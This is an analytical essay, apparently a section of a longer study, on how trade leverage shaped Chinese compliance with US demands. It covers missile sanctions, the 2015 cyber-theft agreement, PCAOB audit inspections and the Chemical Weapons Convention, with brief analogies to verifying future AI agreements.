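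In autumn 1998 Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department, which promotes exports, back to the State Department, effective March 1999. Congress also declared its opposition to a blanket waiver, the main reward in the offer Beijing had turned down six months earlier. Presidents now had to justify each waiver on 13 security and economic points. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox added to the pressure in May 1999 with a report concluding that Chinese acquisitions of American technology over 20 years had harmed US security.

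No president had issued another satellite waiver by October 2003, and China had made no commercial launches since 2000. Washington was therefore poorly placed to deliver the reward it offered in the November 2000 bargain, and it had promised to process licence applications, not to approve them. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that p, the chance of getting the trade if they complied, was low. Congress had similarly reduced the reward for Moscow in 1974, when it capped Soviet credit.

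The United States had never been very consistent about the threat either. Bush approved satellites for Australian and Swedish customers a month before he announced the 1991 sanctions, and Clinton issued waivers just before the 1993 sanctions and while they were in force. The dependence was mutual. American satellite makers wanted cheap Chinese launches, so they had reason to help China keep the trade, and the chief executive of Hughes lobbied the White House against the sanctions.

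### Trade or China's own interests?

The best evidence that trade changed Chinese policy comes from 1991. Washington stopped sales that China wanted, set conditions for resuming them, and resumed them when China gave the pledge. Medeiros considers the sanctions critical. But Deng was also trying to end China's isolation after Tiananmen and revive his economic reforms, against opponents who wanted confrontation with the West. Baker's trip was the first public visit by a senior American official since the killings, and an agreement showed that Deng's approach worked, which mattered much more than access to $30 million worth of computers.

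The two offers of 1998 make a more useful comparison. In April Beijing refused a generous package of satellite launches, and in June it made a missile pledge in exchange for a statement about Taiwan. The comparison is imperfect because the June pledge asked less of China, but it supports Medeiros's view that American officials kept offering money for what had become a political dispute. The 2000 bargain also fits this view. Sanctions were again a threat, but Chinese leaders also wanted a good start with whoever won that year's US presidential election, and one Chinese negotiator said that there was more pressure to reach a deal from home than from Washington.

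China then published its export regulations in 2002, while the satellite ban was in force. It may have hoped this would get the ban lifted, since Washington had made export controls one of its conditions. Washington did not lift the ban, and new sanctions in September 2003 blocked satellite exports for another two years.

Chinese companies also had fewer reasons to export complete missiles as the 1990s went on. The Iran–Iraq war had ended, cheap Russian weapons flooded the market, and the government capped profits on arms exports at 5 per cent. Many army-run companies moved into property and hotels. American permits for satellite launches contributed to this shift by giving aerospace companies a safer source of income than most missile deals. This may have been the permits' most useful effect, and it did not depend on Chinese officials keeping a promise.

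Linking trade to missiles had a drawback that the acceptance rule does not account for. Once Washington treated missile exports as something to bargain over, Beijing did too, and demanded limits on American arms sales to Taiwan in return. Chinese officials argued that those sales were also a form of proliferation. A government that links AI inspections to chips should expect its rival to propose other links, possibly to subjects on which the government is unwilling to make concessions.

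China restrained itself more where it came to accept the reasons for restraint. From 1992 onwards, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, it signed three major treaties, on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and nuclear testing, that it had attacked for years. Medeiros also finds that American pressure worked better on nuclear exports, where Chinese officials gradually accepted that the spread of weapons was bad for China, than on missile exports, which they regarded as ordinary arms sales. China had a reason to keep helping Pakistan, because doing so strengthened a friend against India. A decade of sanctions and rewards led China to supply Pakistan with parts and factories instead of complete missiles, but did not end the help.

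## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 China promised not to hack foreign companies to help its own, less than four weeks after newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. China's missile pledges of the 1990s had mostly followed months of blocked sales, but this promise came before any sanctions took effect. The timing fits Drezner's argument that a target willing to yield usually does so while sanctions are still only a threat. It is much harder to establish whether China kept the promise.

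### Spying for companies

The US government objected to the Chinese state stealing secrets from private companies and passing them to Chinese competitors. It did not object to all Chinese hacking, since it spied on foreign governments itself. Beijing called the objection hypocritical, especially after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, cites a commission that put American losses from intellectual property theft at over $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 per cent. That figure covers more than hacking, and any such estimate is very rough.

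In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398, the first American charges against employees of a foreign state for commercial hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims, most of which were doing business or in trade disputes with Chinese companies. Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China when one officer allegedly stole its pipe designs. Another allegedly stole data on SolarWorld's production costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade case against Chinese manufacturers. Trade gave China something to lose, but it also made American companies' secrets more useful to the Chinese firms that dealt with them.

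The officers were unlikely to stand trial. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that threatened people with more to lose. The order, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2015), allowed the Treasury to freeze hackers' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. It also covered companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets, so a Chinese state-owned company could lose its American banks and customers without having hacked anyone itself.

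At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions under the order. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that about five companies were the likely targets, but that the White House had not made a final decision. According to *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016), officials leaked the plan in order to force action before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington on 24 September. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. After an all-night meeting, the administration shelved the sanctions but kept them as a future option, according to *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015).

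Observers disagreed about whether the threat of sanctions was serious. The legal scholar Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the Obama administration for talking about sanctions without imposing them. The Washington Post's *U.S. Developing Sanctions against China over Cyberthefts* reported that deep trade ties had sometimes made the administration wary of seeming too tough. But a commentator at the Brookings think tank expected Obama to impose sanctions unless China changed its behaviour.

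Beijing clearly took the threat seriously enough to send Meng, but it may have cared more about the state visit than about five companies' access to American markets. An American official said that protecting the visit was clearly the Chinese goal. As with Baker's trip to Beijing in 1991, China faced an economic threat and a diplomatic incentive at the same time, so the agreement can't show how much the economic threat mattered.

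### The promise and the hotline

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The English version of *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2015) has the same wording as the American text, whereas in 1991 the two governments had described China's missile pledge differently. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues thought that China had accepted the American distinction between commercial and security hacking for the first time (*U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, 2015).

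The promise did not forbid spying for national security, so it did not cover that year's theft of US government personnel records, which American officials blamed on China. It was unclear whether it covered secrets stolen from a defence contractor, or from a company whose products had both military and civilian uses. To prove a violation, Washington would have had to show why the hackers took the files and that the Chinese government knew about the theft. Limits on military AI raise the same difficulty of proving purpose.

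The agreement also included no inspections, penalties or neutral judge. Each side promised to answer the other's requests for help with hacking cases, consistent with its own laws. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), officials could use a hotline to escalate problems with those requests. The hotline was narrower than its name suggests and, like the AI incident channel of 2026, required neither government to reveal more than it chose to.

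At the first ministerial meeting, held in Washington that December, the two sides agreed on guidelines for requests, procedures for the hotline and a joint exercise in the spring. China's state news agency reported that an investigation had found the theft of the personnel records to be an ordinary crime, not a state operation. The US government did not comment. The two governments could discuss such cases in the dialogue, but they had no way to settle who was responsible.

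In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said he could still use sanctions against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively". A Chinese company that stopped using stolen secrets might therefore still have been sanctioned for using them earlier. But the US government had sanctioned nobody under the order by mid-October, and more than three years later Segal and Laskai were still urging it to sanction Chinese companies for hacking.

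The summit also offered some economic encouragement. According to the Chinese list, Washington renewed its commitment to encourage commercial high-technology exports to civilian buyers in China, and both sides agreed to speed up talks on an investment treaty. Neither text made these promises conditional on an end to commercial hacking.

### What FireEye could count

The most detailed public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins and monitors its customers' networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests, and identified 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops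 steadily, report says* (2016).

The monthly counts must include break-ins that began earlier and were still going on, because 262 break-ins counted once each over some 40 months would average fewer than seven a month. The decline could therefore partly reflect companies finding and removing old intruders. The counts for the last few months may also be too low, because companies can take a long time to notice a break-in.

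FireEye's data came only from its own investigations and monitoring equipment, and it acknowledged that its coverage varied by region. It identified Chinese groups from clues such as their tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets, but usually could not tell how far the government directed them. The 262 cases also included public bodies and probably much ordinary spying, which the agreement allowed. FireEye noted that it could not always distinguish commercial theft from security espionage without knowing how the hackers used the data. Its figures therefore measure Chinese hacking in general rather than violations of the agreement.

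Some hacking of companies continued. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye described ten cases or clusters of cases and did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network after the agreement in any of them. In several, however, the hackers had stolen passwords or gathered files together, apparently in preparation for theft.

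American officials were also divided at first. In November 2015 the head of US counterintelligence said he had seen "no indication" of a change, while anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial theft. By June 2016, private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

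FireEye's most important finding concerns timing. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a drive against corrupt officials of every rank |
| May 2014 | American prosecutors charge five Chinese officers |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye's monthly counts begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
| August–September 2015 | Newspapers report planned sanctions, and the two presidents reach agreement |
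| December 2015 | China gives its military hackers a new command |
| August 2017 | Washington opens a trade investigation |
| Late 2017 | Chinese hacking increases again, by a US official's later account |
| July 2018 | The first tariffs from the investigation take effect |

### Why the hacking declined

Fear of sanctions cannot have started the decline, because Obama created the sanctions almost a year after it began. The threat of sanctions better explains the agreement itself, and perhaps a further drop that FireEye saw shortly before Xi's visit. The 2014 indictment came at about the right time to affect the wider decline, but it put pressure on China by exposing and embarrassing its officers, not by threatening trade.

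Xi's anti-corruption drive also began early enough to help explain the decline. It targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, so military hackers who did favours for companies would have been at risk. The indictment alleges that Unit 61398 assigned an officer to build a secret database about the steel industry for a state-owned company, which suggests how close those relationships could be. Xi was also bringing the army's many hacking units under tighter control. The new command came too late to explain the start of the decline, although he had taken charge of a central body for internet security in February 2014. FireEye gave weight to both these domestic reforms and American pressure. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely shared the view that the change was part of Xi's own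 efforts. But the public evidence that the reforms had an effect is mostly their timing.

China may instead have stolen as much as before and hidden it better. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have moved commercial espionage from the army's rather careless hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. FireEye's count would then have fallen even if the theft had not. One group did replace its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them in late 2014, but FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups it followed.

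Some known groups also turned to other countries. One that had broken into American organisations until 2014 was active in Taiwan, India and Japan in 2015 and 2016. Reuters reported that another, which had targeted American energy companies, appeared to have moved on to governments in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Security companies could still see these groups in Asia and Russia, which suggests that they had not just become better at hiding. But other, more skilled hackers could have taken over their American work undetected.

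Attacks on American companies probably did decline. Reuters reported that Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in November 2018 that attacks had fallen "dramatically" after the agreement, even as he accused China of violating it. The NSA could see more than FireEye, and Joyce had no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. But much of the decline would probably have happened without the threat of sanctions. China was being asked to promise something it had already partly begun to do, and it did not have to open anything to inspection. This made c low in the acceptance rule, so a modest threat could be enough.

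The promise still had some value. China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, and endorsed the same principle at the G20 summit in November 2015. These commitments gave other governments, including some with much less economic leverage than Washington, a standard for judging Chinese hacking.

### The trade war and the return of hacking

In August 2017 the Trump administration began investigating Chinese technology policy under Section 301 of US trade law, which allows the president to retaliate against unfair practices. The March 2018 report made four main findings, on forced technology transfer, licensing rules, state-backed acquisitions and hacking. The US trade representative's office estimated the total harm from these policies at $50 billion or more a year. By late September the United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, as the law firm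 Thompson Hine (2018) notes.

That November, Joyce said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement. Bloomberg reported that he thought Chinese behaviour had worsened over the previous year, which would date the change to about late 2017. According to the news site MeriTalk, an update to the trade report the same month found that attacks had increased since the spring of 2018 and that China showed "no sign of ceasing" them.

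The criminal cases of 2018 are weaker evidence that the agreement suddenly broke down than they first appear. In October, US prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers over the theft of jet-engine technology, but the alleged hacking had ended by May 2015, before the agreement. In November, they charged a Chinese state-owned chipmaker over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American company Micron. That case mainly involved recruiting people who had access to the secrets, so the hacking pledge did not clearly cover it.

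Two other cases suggest that commercial theft never stopped completely. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. They dated the theft from Trimble to the winter of 2015–16, months after the agreement, but did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering it. In December 2018 they charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security. Since about 2014, the men's group had allegedly been breaking into companies that run other firms' computer networks. Each break-in could expose many clients, and the case supports the suspicion that some of the theft had become harder to see.

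If Joyce's dating is right, the tariffs cannot have caused the first increase, because they began more than six months later. But Chinese leaders could have expected tariffs before then, since Trump had campaigned on confronting China over trade and the investigation was under way by August 2017. The journalist Geller reported that experts believed hacking returned to its earlier pace as trade tensions rose after Trump's election. In Copeland's terms, Beijing's trade expectations may have worsened before its trade did. Most likely, compliance was incomplete from the start, weakened as relations deteriorated, and had little left to support it once the tariffs began.

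The trade war also changed what China could gain by complying. In 2015 Beijing could avoid the threatened sanctions by settling one complaint, but the 2018 tariffs responded to four complaints, and removing them would have required changes to much of China's industrial policy. The Trump administration demanded an end to commercial hacking before it would ease the trade war, but stopping the hacking alone would not have been enough. Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese policymakers may therefore have seen little to gain from honouring the agreement.

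## American inspection of Chinese company audits, 2020–2022

In August 2022 China agreed to let American inspectors read the files of Chinese accounting firms, after refusing for more than a decade. The inspectors came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. If China had kept refusing, a law that Congress passed in 2020 would have forced nearly all the large Chinese companies off those exchanges. This economic threat led Beijing to open records it had treated as possible state secrets, whereas the hacking promise of 2015 had involved no inspectors and the end-use visits of the 1990s had covered few computers.

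### Why accounting files became a security question

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, which an outside accounting firm audits. The firm's working papers record how it did the audit, and can include contracts, bank confirmations and notes of interviews with staff. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the auditors. Congress included foreign auditors because companies from anywhere can raise money in the United States. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech by board member George Botic, quotes the law's drafters as saying that exempting them would have left "a significant loophole".

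The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. By 2022, only mainland China and Hong Kong were still obstructing its inspections. Chinese authorities had invoked state secrets laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), and even the Chinese branches of the Big Four accounting firms did not submit to inspection.

China's security objection had some basis. An oil company's audit file might show what it sells to the armed forces, and a technology company's might describe its dealings with the police. China defines state secrets broadly enough to include some economic information, so an accountant could not easily tell which pages were safe to hand over. Inspectors looking for fraud could learn things useful to American intelligence. Transparency usually carries this kind of security risk, and here it was fairly mild.

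For years, China refused to let the American audit board inspect audits of Chinese companies and faced almost no consequences. Negotiations failed, but the companies went on selling shares in New York. The United States stopped tolerating this around 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented much of its sales.

### The countdown

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020. It works in three steps:

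- Each year the board decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting auditors "completely".
- If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, identifies the listed companies that use those auditors.
- After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares can no longer trade in the United States.

The board made its first finding against China in 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. The Senate had voted in June 2021 to cut the three years to two, which would have moved the ban up to 2023. Congress enacted that change only in late December 2022, after China had complied, but Chinese officials had to allow for the shorter deadline while they negotiated.

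By the end of September 2022 the SEC had identified 164 companies, according to *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2022) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Of these, 131 were Chinese companies on the three main exchanges, together worth $760 billion. They made up half of the Chinese companies listed there but 98 per cent of the total value. Many of the other Chinese companies on those exchanges were small and had auditors outside China, which the board could already inspect.

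The table combines that count with earlier and later ones from the same body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, including those in *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2021) and a 2025 update.

| Date | Chinese companies on the main US exchanges | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 217 | $2.2 trillion |
| May 2021 | 248 | $2.1 trillion |
| June 2022 | 261 | $1.4 trillion |
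| September 2022 | 262 | $776 billion |
| March 2025 | 286 | $1.1 trillion |

These totals overstate what China stood to lose. A company barred from New York still has its factories and customers, and its shares can trade elsewhere. By September 2022, 29 of the companies were also listed in Hong Kong, and Alibaba, the largest, had applied to upgrade its listing there so that it would remain valid if New York expelled the company. New listings also raised little money. Nine Chinese companies that joined the American exchanges between March and September 2022 raised $392 million in total. The likely harm was lower share prices, fewer investors and worse access to capital for the next generation of private companies. Carrying out the threat would also have cost American shareholders money.

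It worked anyway, and the acceptance rule suggests why. Before 2020, q, the chance of keeping the trade after a refusal, was close to 1. The act pushed q towards 0 without much affecting p, the chance of keeping the trade after accepting, because it also lifted the ban once inspectors got in. Suppose p was 0.9 and q was 0.1. China would then accept if the listings were worth more than 1.25 times the net cost of exposure (c − s), whereas with q at 0.9 it would refuse however much they were worth.

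This case is closer to an experiment than most because the demand, the files and the two governments had been the same for years. Diplomacy had failed, and then Congress tied refusal to the loss of listings. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said in a statement that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). Williams had good reason to compliment Congress, but the sequence of events supports her claim.

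### From secrecy rules to a protocol

The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and Chinese policy began to change within weeks. In April the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) published draft changes to its secrecy rules for companies listed abroad. The draft dropped a 2009 provision that Chinese regulators should carry out, or at least lead, any on-site inspection. China would still keep a good deal of control, because companies would have to send the CSRC a written overview of what they planned to give foreign audit regulators and wait for its approval. That month the CSRC also began passing documents to the board for investigations the board had opened in March.

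On 26 August the board signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three conditions:

- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
- They can interview, and take testimony from, anyone involved in the audits.

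The protocol limits who can see sensitive information and how. Chinese regulators may mark sensitive passages as restricted. A small group within the American team can read those passages on a view-only basis and can decide on its own whether the rest of the team needs them. Beijing therefore has some influence over how sensitive information is shared but cannot withhold the information. The SEC's published answers on the deal, quoted by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, rule out withholding or redaction "for any reason".

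The CSRC described the agreement differently, as complying with the laws of both countries. Chinese law required the CSRC to arrange documents and interviews for the Americans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had not seen the text, doubted that access on those terms could be unrestricted. Both descriptions could be true as long as the CSRC arranged everything the board asked for. Each government could therefore tell its own public that it had not given way, which Jackson's announcement in 1974 had made impossible for the Soviet government.

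### The first inspections

More than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They worked there rather than on the mainland, reportedly because of China's pandemic travel and quarantine rules. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual because it was testing Chinese compliance as well as inspecting the audits.

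The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and eight of their audits. Its staff deliberately chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They started with five audits, then added two in which another firm was the main auditor, and one more after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. To test whether documents would leave Chinese control, they asked for two transfers, one halfway through the inspection and one at the end, and received both on time. The China Securities Regulatory Commission produced the witnesses they had named.

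On 15 December 2022, the board declared that it had complete access for the first time and withdrew its 2021 findings (PCAOB, *FACT SHEET*, 2022). Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*, that about 200 companies, including Alibaba, had escaped the threat of delisting.

The PCAOB was judging its own success, and a finding of failure would have set off a financial dispute with China. But it chose difficult audits, and its reports the following May recorded serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each of the seven, staff believed that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. These results make it harder to believe that Beijing showed the inspectors only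 files without problems. They do not mean that the accounts were false. The PCAOB called the deficiency rates unacceptable but in line with first inspections elsewhere, and eight audits picked partly for their risk are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general.

### The state-owned companies that left

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, Sinopec, a Sinopec petrochemical subsidiary in Shanghai, China Life Insurance and the Aluminum Corporation of China. A sixth, Huaneng Power, had left in July. The six were worth $341 billion at the end of June, about a quarter of the value of all Chinese companies on the main American exchanges. Only two large companies owned by the central government remained, both airlines, and they announced their departure the following January.

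The five companies cited low trading in the United States and the cost and trouble of staying listed. These reasons were probably genuine, since all five also had shares in Hong Kong and lost little by delisting, but they don't explain why all five boards decided this on the same day. Many analysts saw the announcements as a sign that Beijing was clearing the way for a deal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thought the finance ministry, which signed the protocol two weeks later, had likely compelled the companies to leave in order to protect sensitive information.

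Delisting protected only the audit files from later years. The board examines past audits, so it could still ask for papers from the years when a company was listed, and its first sample did include state-owned enterprises. If Beijing had considered the existing files too dangerous for Americans to read, the departures would not have solved the problem, and Beijing would have found that autumn's inspections much harder to accept.

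The ride-hailing company DiDi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, less than a year after joining, because its board concluded that it could not otherwise get through a Chinese cybersecurity review. Since February 2022, China had also required companies with personal data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. The United States had forced out some sensitive companies too. In early 2021, the New York Stock Exchange delisted China's three big state telephone companies to comply with an American order against investment in firms tied to the Chinese military.

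The most sensitive companies largely left American exchanges, and this probably made it easier to open the rest to inspection, although no public document proves that Beijing planned it as a trade. The departures reduced c by taking future secrets out of the inspectors' reach. Washington had no reason to object, because the law exists to protect people who buy shares on American exchanges, and a company that leaves no longer needs inspecting. Similar departures would be a problem for an AI agreement. If China opened most of its data centres but withdrew the few that did its most secret work, inspectors would be shut out of the places that worried Washington most.

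### Access in 2025 and 2026

The inspections have continued, and in September 2025 Botic said they were in their fourth year. The board has also punished firms. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong auditor and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

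Critics in Congress think the access is less complete than the board says. Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained in a letter to the SEC that the agreement lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). They did not cite an instance of withholding, and the SEC's published terms contradict the claim. However, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has since raised doubts. In February 2026 he told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the board's new members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

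China was still admitting inspectors that autumn. In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the country's chief securities regulator in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

The threat behind the agreement is weaker than it was in 2022 in two respects. The law firm Linklaters pointed out in *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022) that the finding of full access restarted the countdown. China would now have to obstruct the board for two consecutive years before any company lost its listing, so in principle it could refuse for a year, see how Washington reacted and then give way. More companies are also avoiding Chinese auditors. About 70 companies from mainland China joined American exchanges in roughly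 the first nine months of 2025, most of them with auditors based elsewhere. The act would not affect those companies if Beijing closed its accounting firms to inspectors again. They are mostly small, though, and the threat to a company like Alibaba remains.

The promise may be weaker too. Moolenaar and Scott also argue that Chinese companies cannot operate independently of the Communist Party and that they conceal its control from investors. Inspecting audit papers would not answer that complaint. If Washington began expelling Chinese companies on such grounds, p would fall, and Beijing would have less reason to keep allowing inspections.

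### Audit files and training runs

An audit file mostly describes what a company has already done with its money. Inspecting a frontier training run could reveal how a laboratory builds its models, what they can do and perhaps which work it does for the armed forces. A rival that copied the weights would have the model itself. View-only access is a reasonable safeguard for a sensitive paragraph in a contract, but a poor one for a training method that an expert could understand in an afternoon and reproduce after returning home.

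The American inspectors went to accounting firms, which had already seen the companies' books, rather than to the companies themselves. No outside firm holds similar records of an AI laboratory's training runs, unless the laboratory rents its computing power from a cloud provider. Without such a firm, inspectors would have to start with the laboratory or its data centre.

Beijing could also accept the demand without seeming to submit to a special rule for China. Congress clearly had China in mind in 2020, but the duty to admit inspectors dated from 2002 and also applied to auditors in Chicago and Frankfurt. The board published its three tests in advance, and passing them ended the matter for that year. Drezner argues that a rival resists concessions because it expects each one to lead to another. A fixed, general standard gives it less reason to fear this than a demand written for it alone.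 Washington could offer Beijing similar terms on AI only if American laboratories had to admit inspectors too.

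## Treaties that limit trade to members: chemical weapons and proposals for AI chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private factories and limits what its members can sell to countries that have not joined. It took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. Like the American audit rules, it sets one standard for everybody. Two proposals for governing AI apply the same idea to advanced chips.

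A members-only market can be harder to resist than a threat from one government. Every member promises in advance not to trade with outsiders, so q in the acceptance rule (the chance of keeping the trade after refusing inspection) is low whichever member an outsider approaches. Each new member also leaves the remaining outsiders with one fewer supplier and one fewer customer.

### Three lists of chemicals

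Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The table gives the main rules from the official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

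| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-members | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned | Regular visits and instruments on site |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, for both sales and purchases | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours unless both sides extend it |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours |

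Members can trade Schedule 1 chemicals with each other, but only for research, medicine or protection, and they normally have to give 30 days' notice. They later waived the waiting period for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors compare the plant's records with the company's declaration and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. They can look at storage areas, pipes, control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. These checks can show whether a plant is making a nerve agent without revealing everything about how the company makes its pesticides.

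The treaty also limits how often inspectors come. No Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site gets more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 sites and other large chemical plants together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 340 of these sites reaches that maximum. If it has 1,000, at least 98 per cent of them go without a routine inspection in a given year.

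Members can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under "managed access", the host can protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and insisting that inspectors test samples only for listed chemicals. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must try to show in another way that the room has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

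These limits made the treaty easier to negotiate. The United States had originally demanded inspections "any time, anywhere", and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief from a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, complained that dropping this demand had helped speed up the talks. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a country with something to hide.

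### The American vote

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Iraq, Libya and North Korea had not signed, and opponents thought inspections would burden American companies and still miss cheating abroad.

The companies that would be inspected mostly wanted the treaty. Their main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had been closely involved in the negotiations to protect American business, according to a September 1996 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. That year the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that the industry could lose its place as the world's preferred supplier if the United States stayed out. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (1997), a senator put the industry's exports at $60 billion a year and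 the likely loss at $600 million.

That loss would have been 1 per cent of exports, and even this may be too high, because the White House fact sheet *Industry, business support CWC* gives the association's estimate as $500 million to $600 million of two-way trade, which includes imports. But inspection would also cost most companies little. The administration expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies. More than 90 per cent of these would have to do little more than fill in a two-page form once a year, and only about 140 were likely to receive routine inspections.

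Opponents agreed that trade explained the industry's position, but thought this motive discredited it. A second Heritage Foundation paper pointed out that chemical companies would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out, and suggested that they hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Spring (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the administration's deadline of 29 April artificial. The treaty did take effect that day, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but the Senate could have approved it later, and the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members was still three years away. If the United States had missed the deadline, it would mainly have lost a say in how the OPCW was set up.

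The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997).

The treaty's trade restrictions probably helped more by creating a lobby for ratification than through the money at stake. The White House described them as a way to press "rogue states" to join, but they also gave American companies a reason to urge the Senate to ratify the treaty, including companies that might otherwise have complained about inspectors.

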